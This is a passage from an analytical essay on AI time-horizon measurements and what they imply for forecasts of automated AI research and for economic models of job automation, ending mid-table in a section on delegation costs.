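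Greenblatt also lowered the probability of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%. One reason was that an 80% horizon of one month by the start of 2028 seemed unlikely, because the horizon would have to double every 96 days. That judgment has held up better, since even a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is too slow.

Ajeya Cotra's forecast proved wrong sooner. On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours (median), with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. Cotra started from Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of about five hours. Cotra later said that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and that the median was higher to allow for a possible recent acceleration.

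That allowance was small. Cotra's forecast that the horizon would grow from five hours in late November 2025 to 24 hours by the end of 2026 requires a doubling every 178 days. Two weeks after the forecast, METR released TH1.1, which found doubling times of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Starting from the same five hours, those rates give horizons of 42 and 114 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra's estimate of the starting horizon was good and the formula was right, so most of the error came from the choice of which years to fit.

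By 5 March, Cotra had abandoned the forecast. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours. Of 19 software tasks in METR's suite that would take people more than eight hours, it had solved 14 at least once and four reliably. Agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler, well-specified projects that would take a person weeks or months. Cotra now guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if it could still be measured.

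The second guess may be too high, because it starts from a single noisy measurement. A horizon of about 40 hours would be at the 80th percentile of the January forecast but still well below 100 hours. The second guess requires the horizon to double about every three and a half months from Opus 4.6's 12 hours. That pace is close to METR's later estimate, but METR's interval for Opus 4.6 was very wide. If the model's true horizon was nearer six hours, the same pace would lead to about 50 hours.

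METR's staff forecast no better than outsiders. In an informal poll, they gave an average probability of 68% that METR's 50% horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026 (12 responses) and 29% that it would pass 32 hours (10 responses). If the reports of week-long tasks are right, the horizon passed both thresholds.

### AI 2027 and doublings that get shorter

All of these forecasts assume a constant or nearly constant doubling time, but the best-known forecast built on time horizons, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), does not. It gives a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and superintelligence soon follows. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI and that their medians were somewhat later.

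A supplement to the scenario forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that could do the coding involved in AI research much faster and more cheaply than a company's best engineers. One of its two methods was the formula above, using 80% horizons and a range of guesses for each input. The supplement gave substantial weight to a version in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes $D$ months, then $n$ doublings take:

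$$D\,\frac{1-0.9^{\,n}}{0.1}$$

The result stays below $10D$ for any $n$, so the horizon becomes infinite after ten times the length of the first doubling. The table compares the two kinds of growth, assuming a starting horizon of 15 minutes and a first doubling that takes four months. The 15-minute horizon was METR's 80% figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Target | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
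|---|---|---|
| Working month | 38 months | 25 months |
| Working year | 52 months | 30 months |
| Ten working years | 65 months | 33 months |
| No limit | never | 40 months |

When each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last, the choice of target horizon barely affects the forecast date. A forecaster who thinks a superhuman coder needs a ten-year horizon gets a date only eight months later than one who thinks a one-month horizon is enough.

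In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), the pseudonymous critic titotal pointed out that the starting horizon also has little effect on the forecast date when each doubling takes less time than the last. If the best agents of early 2025 had had an 80% horizon of 0.9 seconds instead of 15 minutes, a thousandfold reduction, they would reach a horizon of one working year 40 months later at a constant doubling time, but less than seven months later with shrinking doubling times. The date therefore depends mainly on the assumed shape of the curve. titotal also argued that the curve fitted past horizons poorly and that the supplement gave too little justification for it.

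Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed that titotal had found some real mistakes and paid a $500 reward for them, but replied that superhuman coders by 2027 remained a serious possibility. One defence of the curve against the 0.9-second example is that nobody would have assumed a four-month doubling time that was about to shorten if agents had still been failing at one-second tasks, so the starting point and the curve are not really separate inputs. But the forecast then becomes a judgment about how close AI already is to handling tasks of any length, and METR's data provide little evidence about that.

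Early results fell short of the faster-than-exponential line in *AI 2027*. A reader commenting on a post by tdo noted that the line reached an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of 2025, while GPT-5 had 25 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, had about 27 minutes. On that line, the 80% horizon would have doubled four times from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but Opus 4.5 was less than one doubling ahead of Sonnet. At 50% reliability, it was 2.4 doublings ahead, so the size of the miss depends heavily on the level of reliability. Naam puts the scenario's 80% horizons at 111 times OpenAI's workplace horizon and 114 times Google's, although part of that gap presumably comes from comparing tests with workplaces.

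The scenario as a whole has been more accurate than its horizon curve. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on its quantitative predictions had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they later raised this to about 75%. They were grading their own work, and the result depends on how one averages quite different predictions. At 65% of the predicted pace, the scenario's takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029.

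### Why a horizon might become infinite

The case for faster-than-exponential growth doesn't depend on the curve in *AI 2027*. People can work on projects that last for years. An AI that could do everything people can do would keep up with them on tasks of any length, so its horizon would in some sense be infinite. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if such an AI is possible, growth must at some point become faster than exponential.

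METR's horizon doesn't quite capture this, because it requires the same success rate at every length and people don't achieve that either. METR's baseliners also fail more often on longer tasks. Extending a success curve for the baseliners to tasks of one month gives them a success rate of about 3%. One proposal is therefore to measure an agent's horizon relative to people, as the longest task on which it succeeds at least as often as they do. If the agent's success curve has intercept $\alpha$ and slope $\beta$, and the human curve has $\alpha_h$ and $\beta_h$, the curves cross at a task length of $t$ minutes, where:

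$$\log_2 t = \frac{\alpha-\alpha_h}{\beta-\beta_h}$$

The 50% horizon depends on $\alpha/\beta$, so it stays finite as long as longer tasks are harder for the agent at all. The human-relative horizon becomes infinite as soon as the agent's success declines no faster with length than people's does, provided that the agent is better at short tasks. Suppose the agent's intercept is 5, people's is 3, and people's slope is 0.4. As the agent's slope falls, the two measures come apart:

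| Agent's slope $\beta$ | 50% horizon | Human-relative horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 5.4 hours | 17 hours |
| 0.50 | 17 hours | 17,500 hours |
| 0.45 | 37 hours | 2 million years |
| 0.40 | 97 hours | no limit |

In METR's data, GPT-5 did at least as well as the human baseliners on tasks of up to about four and a half hours. This length, its human-relative horizon, was nearly twice its 50% horizon. Human-relative horizons had been doubling every 1.9 months, compared with seven months for 50% horizons over the same period. A curve that can reach infinity fitted the human-relative horizons somewhat better than an exponential did, and it implied that AI would overtake METR's baseliners on tasks of every length around the middle of 2026.

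Claude Opus 4.5 then got a human-relative horizon of 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. This reflects the measure more than the model, because when two lines are almost parallel, a tiny change in either moves their crossing point enormously. If well-motivated people would succeed about twice as often as METR's baseliners on the longest tasks, the same calculation would give Opus 4.5 a horizon of 36 minutes. METR has acknowledged that its baseliners did not have strong incentives to persist, so they may have failed some tasks only because they gave up. The result could still be useful evidence that Opus 4.5 had roughly caught up with those particular people on those tasks, but it can't support a date for matching a motivated professional on a year-long project.

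The statistical case for an infinite horizon is also weak. The agents' slopes are very noisy from one model to the next, and the trend across all companies' models became statistically significant only when Opus 4.5 was added. The faster curve's advantage over an exponential depends on which early models the analyst leaves out. For METR's ordinary 50% horizons, the same comparison favoured the exponential.

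A faster trend in the ordinary horizon wouldn't settle the matter. The recent pace may come partly from reinforcement learning, which companies could scale up quickly while it used a small share of their computing power. Once it uses a large share, growth could slow to its earlier rate. Nguyen and Fithian also found an uneven relation between human time and difficulty, which could itself produce a faster trend.

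Greenblatt accepts that growth will eventually be faster than exponential but doubts that this will matter much before agents have an 80% horizon of one month. Greenblatt thinks the skills people use on tasks of a few months are enough for tasks of several years, but the skills for tasks of a day or a week are not enough for tasks of several months. If so, people's skills become general at tasks of around a few months, and Greenblatt expects AI to reach that point at longer task lengths. In August 2025, Greenblatt put the chance that this effect would halve the average doubling time before the one-month mark at 10% to 15%, and reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, put it at about 35%. They disagree about the task length at which longer tasks stop being harder for AI, and METR's suites had almost no tasks in that range.

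### Which horizon would mean automated research

Cotra gives a reason to think the crucial length might be much shorter. Several people can't usefully split up the debugging of one failed test, because each step depends on the last. But splitting up a month's software project often makes it go faster, and a project requiring many years of work nearly always consists of smaller pieces. If that holds generally, agents that consistently complete 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, with some agents dividing up the work and others carrying it out.

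Cotra doubts that this would fully work. People on a large project benefit from understanding all of it in ways that written plans don't capture, and dividing six months' work into pieces that don't need that understanding might take two months. But agents are cheap and can keep doing tedious work, so they can document far more than human teams do, and the approach could work for many software projects. A colleague of Cotra's at METR has proposed measuring long tasks by the calendar time a large team would need. Under that measure, a task would count as short if it is large only because it contains a lot of work that many people could do at once.

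Greenblatt's view implies a much later date. Even after agents reach 80% reliability on one-month benchmark tasks, Greenblatt expects them to take about two more years to fully automate research engineering, and perhaps another 3 to 18 months to automate AI research as a whole. An 80-hour target and a three-year target differ by more than six doublings, which is nearly two years at METR's current doubling time and about three and a half at the original one. Forecasters can't determine which target is right from the tests that produce the trend. They would need a record of which parts of the research process agents had taken over at each horizon so far, and would still have to extrapolate to the parts that remain.

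At the end of 2025, the AI Futures Project built the AI Futures Model, a successor to the *AI 2027* forecast. At the time it considered METR's time-horizon measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", a line quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. The model forecasts when a company will have an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecast is based mainly on effective compute, which is the computing power used to train an AI, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The forecaster picks the horizon an Automated Coder would need, and the model estimates how much effective compute corresponds to that horizon and when a company will have it. The model also allows for AI speeding up research along the way.

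One parameter sets how much easier or harder each successive doubling of the horizon becomes. Varying it within the range people find plausible can move the forecast arrival of the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050.

In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's by a similar amount. The update shortened the doubling time to between 4 and 4.5 months and cut the required 80% horizon from three years to one. At a constant doubling time, the lower requirement alone brings the date forward by six or seven months. That requirement changed mostly because the forecasters revised their judgment, while the faster doubling time came from METR's measurements.

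By August, the forecasters had lost confidence in this approach. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) call its weaknesses huge. They don't know which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does, and people disagree strongly about how much faster than exponential the growth will be. They kept horizons as one of three methods but gave the most weight to a method based on uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work with AI than without it. The third method extrapolates the leading company's revenue.

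The uplift method applies the same formula to uplift minus one, which Lifland and colleagues assume grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. With these estimates, uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date in the spring of 2028.

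The target uplift is easier to pin down than the target horizon, which is guessed, because an Automated Coder must by definition make a very large difference to coding. Using the full model's median requirement of 32 instead of 20 would add less than four months to the wait. But the starting uplift is much less certain than the starting horizon, which is measured. METR's study of software developers gave an uplift as low as 1.04, which METR considers biased downwards, and a survey of Anthropic's employees gave an average of 4. With Kokotajlo's other two numbers unchanged, an uplift of 1.04 implies a wait of 44 months and an uplift of 4 implies a wait of 13.

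Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same date and took this as a reason for more confidence. The agreement is weaker evidence because the same people chose the parameters for all three methods, so the inputs were not independent. The forecasters concede that they may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results first.

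Three months later they changed their forecasts again, this time relying little on time horizons. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. With this milestone, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given the milestone a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They changed their forecasts mainly because of METR's assessment of Anthropic, from which they calculated that AI was speeding up progress there by a factor of 1.7.

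The five simple models in the November update forecast a Superhuman AI Researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028 without extrapolating a time horizon. They use research judgment, self-reported uplift, the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated, the growth of uplift relative to the ECI, and a small model of AI improving its own software.

Lifland and colleagues also kept only those runs of the AI Futures Model in which AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, and got a median of February 2027. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, which were the most aggressive, the model's probability of a speed-up that large by November 2026 was less than 4%. The February date therefore comes from the model's most extreme runs, and Lifland and colleagues reached no firm conclusion about why the other runs had been wrong.

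## How economists relate task length to jobs

Economists ask how AI will affect jobs of every kind, while forecasters of AI progress mostly care about AI research. Economists use task-based models, which are older than the time horizon. In these models, a job is a set of tasks, and employers give each task to a person or a machine, depending on which does it more cheaply.

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, use such a model to separate two effects of technology. Machines displace people from existing tasks, and new tasks appear in which people have the advantage. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slow growth of employment over the preceding three decades to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, fewer new tasks, and slower productivity growth.

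For the economy as a whole, Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, reduces the calculation to a version of Hulten's theorem, a standard result about how savings in one part of an economy add up:

$$\text{productivity gain} \approx \sum_i s_i c_i$$

Here $s_i$ is task $i$'s share of the economy, and $c_i$ is the proportion of the task's cost that AI saves. If AI saved 30% of the cost of tasks that make up 5% of the economy, productivity would rise by about 1.5%.

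To use this formula, an economist has to know which tasks AI can do, how much working time people spend on them, and what it costs to have AI do them and a person check the results. A time horizon helps only with the first of these, and mainly for software. It also can't measure the new tasks that Acemoglu and Restrepo consider so important, because evaluators test agents on tasks people already do.

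### Forty hours of short tasks and forty hours of long ones

GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 137 minutes on METR's first task suite. The share of a working week it could do depends on how the week divides into tasks. The table applies GPT-5's success curve to four different weeks.

| Forty hours of work | Number of tasks | Success rate | Hours of work completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15-minute tasks | 160 | 86% | 34 |
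| One-hour tasks | 40 | 66% | 26 |
| Eight-hour tasks | 5 | 26% | 11 |
| A single 40-hour task | 1 | 9% | 4 (on average) |

The same agent completes most of one week's work and almost none of another's. An economist couldn't tell from the agent's time horizon alone which week a job resembled.

Most jobs mix short and long tasks. Suppose an employee spends 16 hours a week on 64 fifteen-minute tasks and 24 hours on three eight-hour tasks. GPT-5's curve predicts that it would succeed on 83% of the tasks, but on tasks that make up only 50% of the hours. Employers pay for hours, so the 50% is closer to what an economist needs, but calculating it from a list of tasks requires knowing how long each one takes.

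*Are we there yet*, a podcast episode about METR's original paper, asks whether completing one ten-hour task is equivalent to reliably completing ten one-hour subtasks. The two are not equivalent on GPT-5's curve, which gives a 23% chance of success on a ten-hour task but less than a 2% chance of success on all ten one-hour tasks if they were independent. However, an employer with ten separate one-hour tasks seldom needs all ten to succeed, and could expect GPT-5 to complete six or seven.

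METR doesn't count a batch of separate short tasks as one long task. Jobs contain many such batches, so an economist has to decide how to divide them before applying the curve.

### Databases that list tasks without durations

Economists usually take their lists of tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. It divides 1,016 occupations into 18,796 tasks. Workers report how often they do each task and how important it is, but O\*NET doesn't record how long the task takes each time.

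Researchers have therefore had to improvise. In their 2024 ranking of the occupations most exposed to AI, which reached newspapers and government reports, Eloundou and colleagues gave an occupation's core tasks a weight of 1 and its supplementary tasks 0.5. Under this scheme, massage therapists appear highly exposed because AI could help with 44% of their tasks, such as keeping treatment records. But those tasks take up only about 16% of their working time, according to Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) in *Estimating time spent on work tasks*.

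To get such estimates, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues first converted O\*NET's frequencies into occurrences per day. They then had a language model, GPT-5.2, compare pairs of tasks within each occupation and pick the longer one. Finally, they used an algorithm to search for durations that fitted both the frequencies and the rankings and added up to a seven-hour day. For 64% of occupations, no set of durations satisfied every ranking, so they had to drop some rankings.

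They checked the rankings against those of 10 or 11 workers in each of five occupations. The estimates agreed with the workers' combined ranking about as well as a typical worker's ranking did. This supports the order of the tasks, but nobody timed the workers, so the durations are less certain.

Weighting tasks by the time they take replaced 11 of the 25 occupations most exposed to AI. Nine of the 11 that left the list were clerical or customer service jobs, such as telemarketers and brokerage clerks. Actuaries, statisticians and economists were among those that replaced them. AI could substantially speed up only 37% of actuaries' tasks, but those tasks take an estimated 89% of their time. For forest and conservation workers, the share falls from 29% of tasks to about 4% of time.

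Even accurate time shares wouldn't be enough to apply a success curve, because an agent's chance of success depends on how long each occurrence of a task takes. A task can fill most of a week through a few long occurrences or many short ones. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues estimate only one length per task, and an average can mislead. If a recurring task takes 15 minutes nine times out of ten and eight hours the tenth time, the average is about an hour, for which GPT-5's curve predicts 66% success. But the eight-hour cases take up most of the working time, and the agent would complete only about 40% of the work, measured in hours.

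### How workers graded AI on short and long tasks

All these calculations use a success curve from software tests. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, measured one for a much broader range of work. They used GPT-4 to select the O\*NET tasks on which a language model might save at least 10% of a worker's time, about 63% of the total. GPT-5 then turned each task into specific, self-contained assignments of around 150 words. The results cover 12,078 assignments based on 6,648 tasks.

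Each assignment went to five language models from a pool of 41 released between June 2023 and August 2025. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation graded the answers without being told that AI had written them. They also estimated how long the assignment would take a person, and the median estimate was 2.75 hours. On the nine-point scale, a 7 meant that the answer only just met the requirements but a manager would accept it without edits. Of more than 60,000 grades, 60% were 7 or higher.

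Success hardly depended on length. If $T$ is the human time in minutes, the fitted curve for a grade of at least 7 is:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = 1.02 - 0.27\log_{10} T$$

A tenfold increase in task length therefore lowers the success rate by only six or seven percentage points. The next table compares this curve with GPT-5's curve on METR's tasks.

| Human time | GPT-5 on METR's tasks | 41 models on labour-market tasks |
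|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% | 67% |
| One hour | 66% | 63% |
| Eight hours | 26% | 57% |
| 40 hours | 9% | 53% |

On the flatter curve, the length of a job's tasks makes little difference. AI would complete about 27 hours of a week made up of fifteen-minute tasks and 23 hours of a week made up of eight-hour tasks.

Mertens and colleagues reanalysed METR's original data and got a slope of −1.08, four times as steep as the slope in their own labour-market data. The real gap is probably larger, because the −1.08 presumably comes from fitting one curve to all of METR's models, which flattens it. GPT-5's slope alone is about −1.9 in the same units. Fitting each model separately made little difference in the labour-market data.

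A horizon calculated from such a flat curve is almost meaningless. The pooled curve gives a 50% horizon of about 100 hours and an 80% horizon of under three seconds. Doubling times are similarly misleading. Mertens and colleagues found that the length of task the best models could complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, which is faster than METR's estimate. But on their curve, a rise in the success rate from 60% to 62% is enough to double that length, whereas on GPT-5's curve it takes a rise from 50% to 64%. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by the success rate at a fixed length, which rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year.

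### Sudden or gradual automation

The slope of the curve determines how abruptly AI becomes able to do tasks of a given length. Mertens and colleagues compare a steep curve to a crashing wave. As the curve shifts towards longer tasks, AI goes from failing at nearly all tasks of some length to succeeding at nearly all of them, while its success rate on much shorter and much longer tasks hardly changes. A flat curve is more like a rising tide, with success improving a little at every length.

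As a rough estimate, raising the success rate on a task from 20% to 80% takes nearly five doublings of the horizon with GPT-5's slope. That is about a year and a half at METR's latest doubling time and just under three years at the original one. With the slope and pace that Mertens and colleagues measured, the same rise takes nearly eight years. Workers would therefore have some warning even in a "crashing wave", though perhaps not enough to retrain.

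Even slow gains in success rates can lead to widespread automation, because rates on labour-market tasks were already high. On tasks of about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If that pace continues, Mertens and colleagues expect success rates of 88% to 97% on most text-based tasks by 2030, at the minimally acceptable standard. They consider this an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow.

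Success also depended only weakly on task length within single groups of occupations, so testing different occupations doesn't fully explain the flat slope. In about half of the groups, success showed no clear relation to length. Computer and mathematical jobs, which are closest to METR's tasks, had a slope of −0.29, nearly the same as the whole sample's.

Errors in the workers' time estimates would flatten the curve, but Mertens and colleagues calculate that the median estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to turn METR's slope into theirs. An error that large seems unlikely, even given the poor record of experts who estimate human times for METR.

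The answer format is a more plausible explanation. Models had to answer in at most 700 words, yet the computer and mathematical tasks took people an average of 20 hours. Someone reading a short answer can't easily tell whether it would work, whereas METR runs the agent's program to score it. Workers may also have counted time they would normally spend gathering information that the assignment already supplied, in which case the model did a shorter task than the one recorded. Mertens and colleagues point out that most answers stayed well under the word limit and that they kept only assignments workers considered realistic. They concede that the survey leaves out work with files, software and other people.

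The curve is therefore good evidence of how often workers would accept a short written answer, but weaker evidence of whether AI could carry out a 20-hour project. Researchers could test the explanation by having workers use a sample of the answers and recording how much time the workers still needed.

### Why usage data give longer horizons

AI companies can also look at what happens when people bring their own tasks. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) analysed a million Claude.ai conversations and a million API records from November 2025. Claude.ai is Anthropic's chat service, and businesses use the API to build Claude into their own software. Claude itself estimated from each transcript how long the task would take a person alone and whether the AI had succeeded.

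In the API data, the success rate fell from about 60% on tasks of under an hour to about 45% on tasks of five hours or more, and the fitted line crosses 50% at 3.5 hours. On Claude.ai, the success rate fell so slowly that the line reaches 50% only when extrapolated to about 19 hours. METR's horizon for Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the best models Anthropic then offered, was about two hours.

In a conversation, a user can divide a long task into steps, check each one and correct mistakes before they spread. The 19 hours therefore apply to a person and an AI working together, whereas METR tests agents working without this help.

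Like OpenAI's researchers, users also choose which tasks to give the AI, and they tend to withhold those they expect it to fail. Suppose that half of the tasks of every length are easy for an agent, with a half-life of eight hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. The agent's 50% horizon across all these tasks is about 2.4 hours. If users give it every easy task but only one in five of the hard ones, the measured horizon rises to about six hours, even though the agent is the same.

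Appel and colleagues warn that this selection could also hide progress if users give better models harder versions of the same tasks. Usage data are better evidence of what people currently get from AI than of what it could do with the tasks they don't give it.

Appel and colleagues also combined their success rates with time shares, much as an economist would want to do with a horizon. For each occupation they calculated "effective AI coverage", the share of a worker's day that Claude could complete successfully. If $w_i$ is the share of working time that task $i$ takes and $p_i$ is Claude's success rate on it, then:

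$$\text{effective coverage} = \sum_i w_i p_i$$

Data entry workers have one of the highest scores. People had used Claude for only two of the occupation's nine tasks, but one of these, entering data from documents, takes up most of the working day. Microbiologists score lower than one would expect from the number of tasks covered, because they spend much of their time on laboratory work that Claude can't do.

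Success rates also greatly affect estimates for the whole economy. From time savings alone, Appel and colleagues calculated that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth over a decade. Multiplying each saving by the success rate lowered this to 1.2 points for Claude.ai and 1.0 for the API, before accounting for bottlenecks. Even these figures may be too high if users avoid tasks they expect Claude to fail, because Claude would succeed less often on those tasks than on the ones users chose.

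### Economic models that take the horizon as an input

Some economists use METR's trend directly. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of whether coding agents will lead companies to stop buying software, extends the trend to estimate when the horizon would reach a working day, week, month and year. The fit leaves out models with horizons above 16 hours, a range where METR considers measurements unreliable. The study treats the dates as extrapolations and does not claim that customers will leave their suppliers when agents reach these horizons. That caution seems right, because building a program is only part of what a software supplier does.

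Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the horizon a much larger role. Tadepalli asks whether AI could keep speeding up AI research with no growth in computing power or human staff, an outcome known as a software intelligence explosion. In this model, AI research is itself a bundle of tasks. The horizon determines what share of them AI can do, through the formula:

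$$1-\alpha = \bar{F}_0\left(\frac{h}{h_0}\right)^{-k}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of research work that AI can do and $h$ is the horizon. $\bar{F}_0$ is the share of work in tasks longer than some reference length $h_0$, and $k$ describes how quickly the amount of work falls off as tasks get longer. With Tadepalli's estimate of 1.31 for $k$, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that people still do.

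Tadepalli then asks whether this happens fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The model summarises the answer in a "capability return", which has to exceed 1:

$$r_C = \frac{k\,s\,g_h}{(1-\sigma)\,g_R}$$

The horizon grows at a rate $g_h$ of 1.93 a year on a logarithmic scale, or a doubling every 131 days. Better software accounts for 46% of this growth (the share $s$), and more computing power accounts for the rest. Research staff grow at a rate $g_R$ of 0.86, and $\sigma$, which measures how easily one research task can replace another, is set at 0.61. These values give a capability return of about 3.5, well above the threshold.

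AI also has to become more efficient, so that the same amount of computing power can do more and more research. Tadepalli puts the return on efficiency at only 1.07. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of simulations, though Tadepalli cautions against reading this as a probability. Uncertainty about efficiency explained 45% of the variation in the outcome. Uncertainty about the horizon's growth explained almost none, so a better estimate of METR's doubling time would hardly change the conclusion.

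The conversion from horizon to share of work is less well supported than the growth rate. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and no longer ones. This would count a week of fifteen-minute tasks as fully automated and a week of eight-hour tasks as not automated. Tadepalli partly justifies the assumption with Ord's constant-risk model, which Ord has since withdrawn.

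If agents' success rates fall gradually as tasks get longer, the automation of research work would be slower, possibly by enough to prevent the explosion. With GPT-5's slope, doubling the horizon multiplies an agent's odds of failure on every task by about 0.57. No matter how researchers divide their time among tasks, a doubling can then eliminate at most 43% of the remaining failures, rather than 60% of the remaining work. That would reduce the capability return to a little over 2, which is still enough for the explosion. With the slope that Mertens and colleagues found, the return would fall to about 0.5 even at their faster doubling time, which is too low. AI research is probably closer to METR's tasks than to theirs.

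Tadepalli also estimates $k$ mainly from the lengths of 96 tasks in TH1.1. METR assembled these tasks to test agents, so their lengths may not match how researchers spend their time. Tadepalli's range for $k$ is 0.52 to 1.87, so agents could take over between 30% and 73% of the remaining work when their time horizon doubles. Anthropic has better data, having sorted its own model research into 378 categories weighted by staff time, but it publishes only totals.

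### Objections to length as a measure, and METR's answers

Some critics doubt that length is the right measure. *Are we there yet* asks whether economic value would be better, as in GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark that compares AI output with professionals' work in 44 occupations. An hour of a surgeon's time and an hour of a clerk's count equally in a horizon but not in Hulten's theorem. Multiplying human time by the wage could correct for this, so length is still usable, but a horizon alone doesn't measure economic value.

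Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* (2026) more broadly calls the use of benchmarks to predict when AI will do people's jobs "fundamentally flawed" and uses GDPval as its main example. If that is right, measuring tasks in dollars instead of hours won't improve these predictions much, because both kinds of test give the AI a ready-made task.

Email is a good example of the difficulty. *Where's my ten minute AGI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks why companies haven't automated it, given that language models write reasonable messages. Part of the answer is that the models lack context and aren't reliable enough. The essay argues that demanding higher reliability can shrink a one-hour horizon more than tenfold. GPT-5's curve predicts that it will fail about one in seven fifteen-minute tasks, a rate few people would tolerate from an assistant who answers their email.

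METR accepts much of this and warns against reading a horizon as the share of a job that an agent can do. It expects horizons at stricter success rates to grow about as fast as the 50% horizon, because its 50% and 80% trends have been similar. If so, a horizon one-tenth as long as the 50% horizon would reach the latter's current length in only about a year at the latest doubling time. OpenAI's data on delegated research give reason to doubt this, because the implied 80% horizon barely grew while the 50% horizon more than doubled.

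METR's warning that horizons vary widely across the economy doesn't fully answer Mertens and colleagues. A horizon can differ greatly between occupations and still be useful, but not if success hardly depends on task length. Nguyen and Fithian list the labour-market survey among the challenges to the measure's validity outside software, along with an earlier study by METR researchers. They recommend publishing each agent's success rate at every task length alongside its horizon. An economist who had those rates and knew how long a job's tasks took would not need the horizon.

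## Why longer horizons need not raise output in step

Even an accurate success rate for every task in a job wouldn't show how much an employer gains from an AI agent. Someone has to explain each task to the agent, check the result, and do the work by hand if the agent fails. Whether any time saved raises output depends on the rest of the work, including the parts no agent can do.

### When handing over a task saves time

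Suppose a task takes a person $T$ hours by hand, briefing the agent and checking its work take $v$ hours, and the agent succeeds with probability $p$. If the person redoes every failed task from the beginning, delegation takes this many hours of human work on average:

$$v + (1-p)\,T$$

Delegation saves time only if this is less than $T$, so $p$ must exceed $v/T$. It then saves a share $p - v/T$ of the person's time.

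An agent might have a 50% horizon of two hours and log-odds of success that fall by 0.5 each time the task length for a human doubles, slightly more slowly than GPT-5's. On a two-hour task that needs half an hour of briefing and checking, the expected human time is $0.5 + 0.5 \times 2 = 1.5$ hours, a saving of 25%. On an eight-hour task, the agent succeeds only 27% of the time. If briefing and checking take an hour, the expected human time is $1 + 0.73 \times 8 = 6.84$ hours, which still saves about 15%.

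It can therefore make sense to delegate a task at which the agent will probably fail, and a 50% chance of success has no special economic meaning. The two-hour task is worth delegating if the success rate is above 25%, and the eight-hour task if it is above 12.5%. But a fifteen-minute task that takes ten minutes to explain and check is worth delegating only if the success rate is above 67%.

The next table shows the longest task worth delegating if briefing the agent and checking its work take a fixed share of the time a human would need to do the task. It uses GPT-5's success curve on METR's first task suite, where its 50% horizon was 2.3 hours.

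| Briefing and checking, as a share of human time | Longest task worth delegating |
|---|---|
| 10% | 34 hours |
| 25% | 8.8 hours |
| 50% | 2.3 hours |
| 75% | 36 minutes |
| 90% | 9 minutes |

An employer who cuts checking time from half of a task's length to a quarter can give the same agent tasks nearly four times as long. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, as Kinniment and colleagues estimated, the employer would otherwise have to wait about seven months for an agent that could take on tasks of that length.

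The formula can overstate the saving because it assumes that the checker catches every failure. If one failure in ten slipped through in the two-hour example and later took 12 hours to fix, the average time per task would rise to two hours and the saving would disappear. The formula can also understate the saving because it treats failed attempts as worthless. If a failed attempt typically did half the work, the average time would fall to one hour. The formula also leaves out the price of running the agent, which is no longer trivial everywhere. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at public prices.

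For longer tasks, $v$ can also include steering the agent while it works. OpenAI reported in September that, over the preceding six months, people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

A longer horizon raises $p$ but doesn't necessarily lower $v$, and $v$ limits how much faster people can work. The next table shows the two-hour task as the agent's horizon grows.

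| Agent's 50% horizon | Success on the two-hour task | Human time needed | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 50% | 90 minutes | 1.3× |
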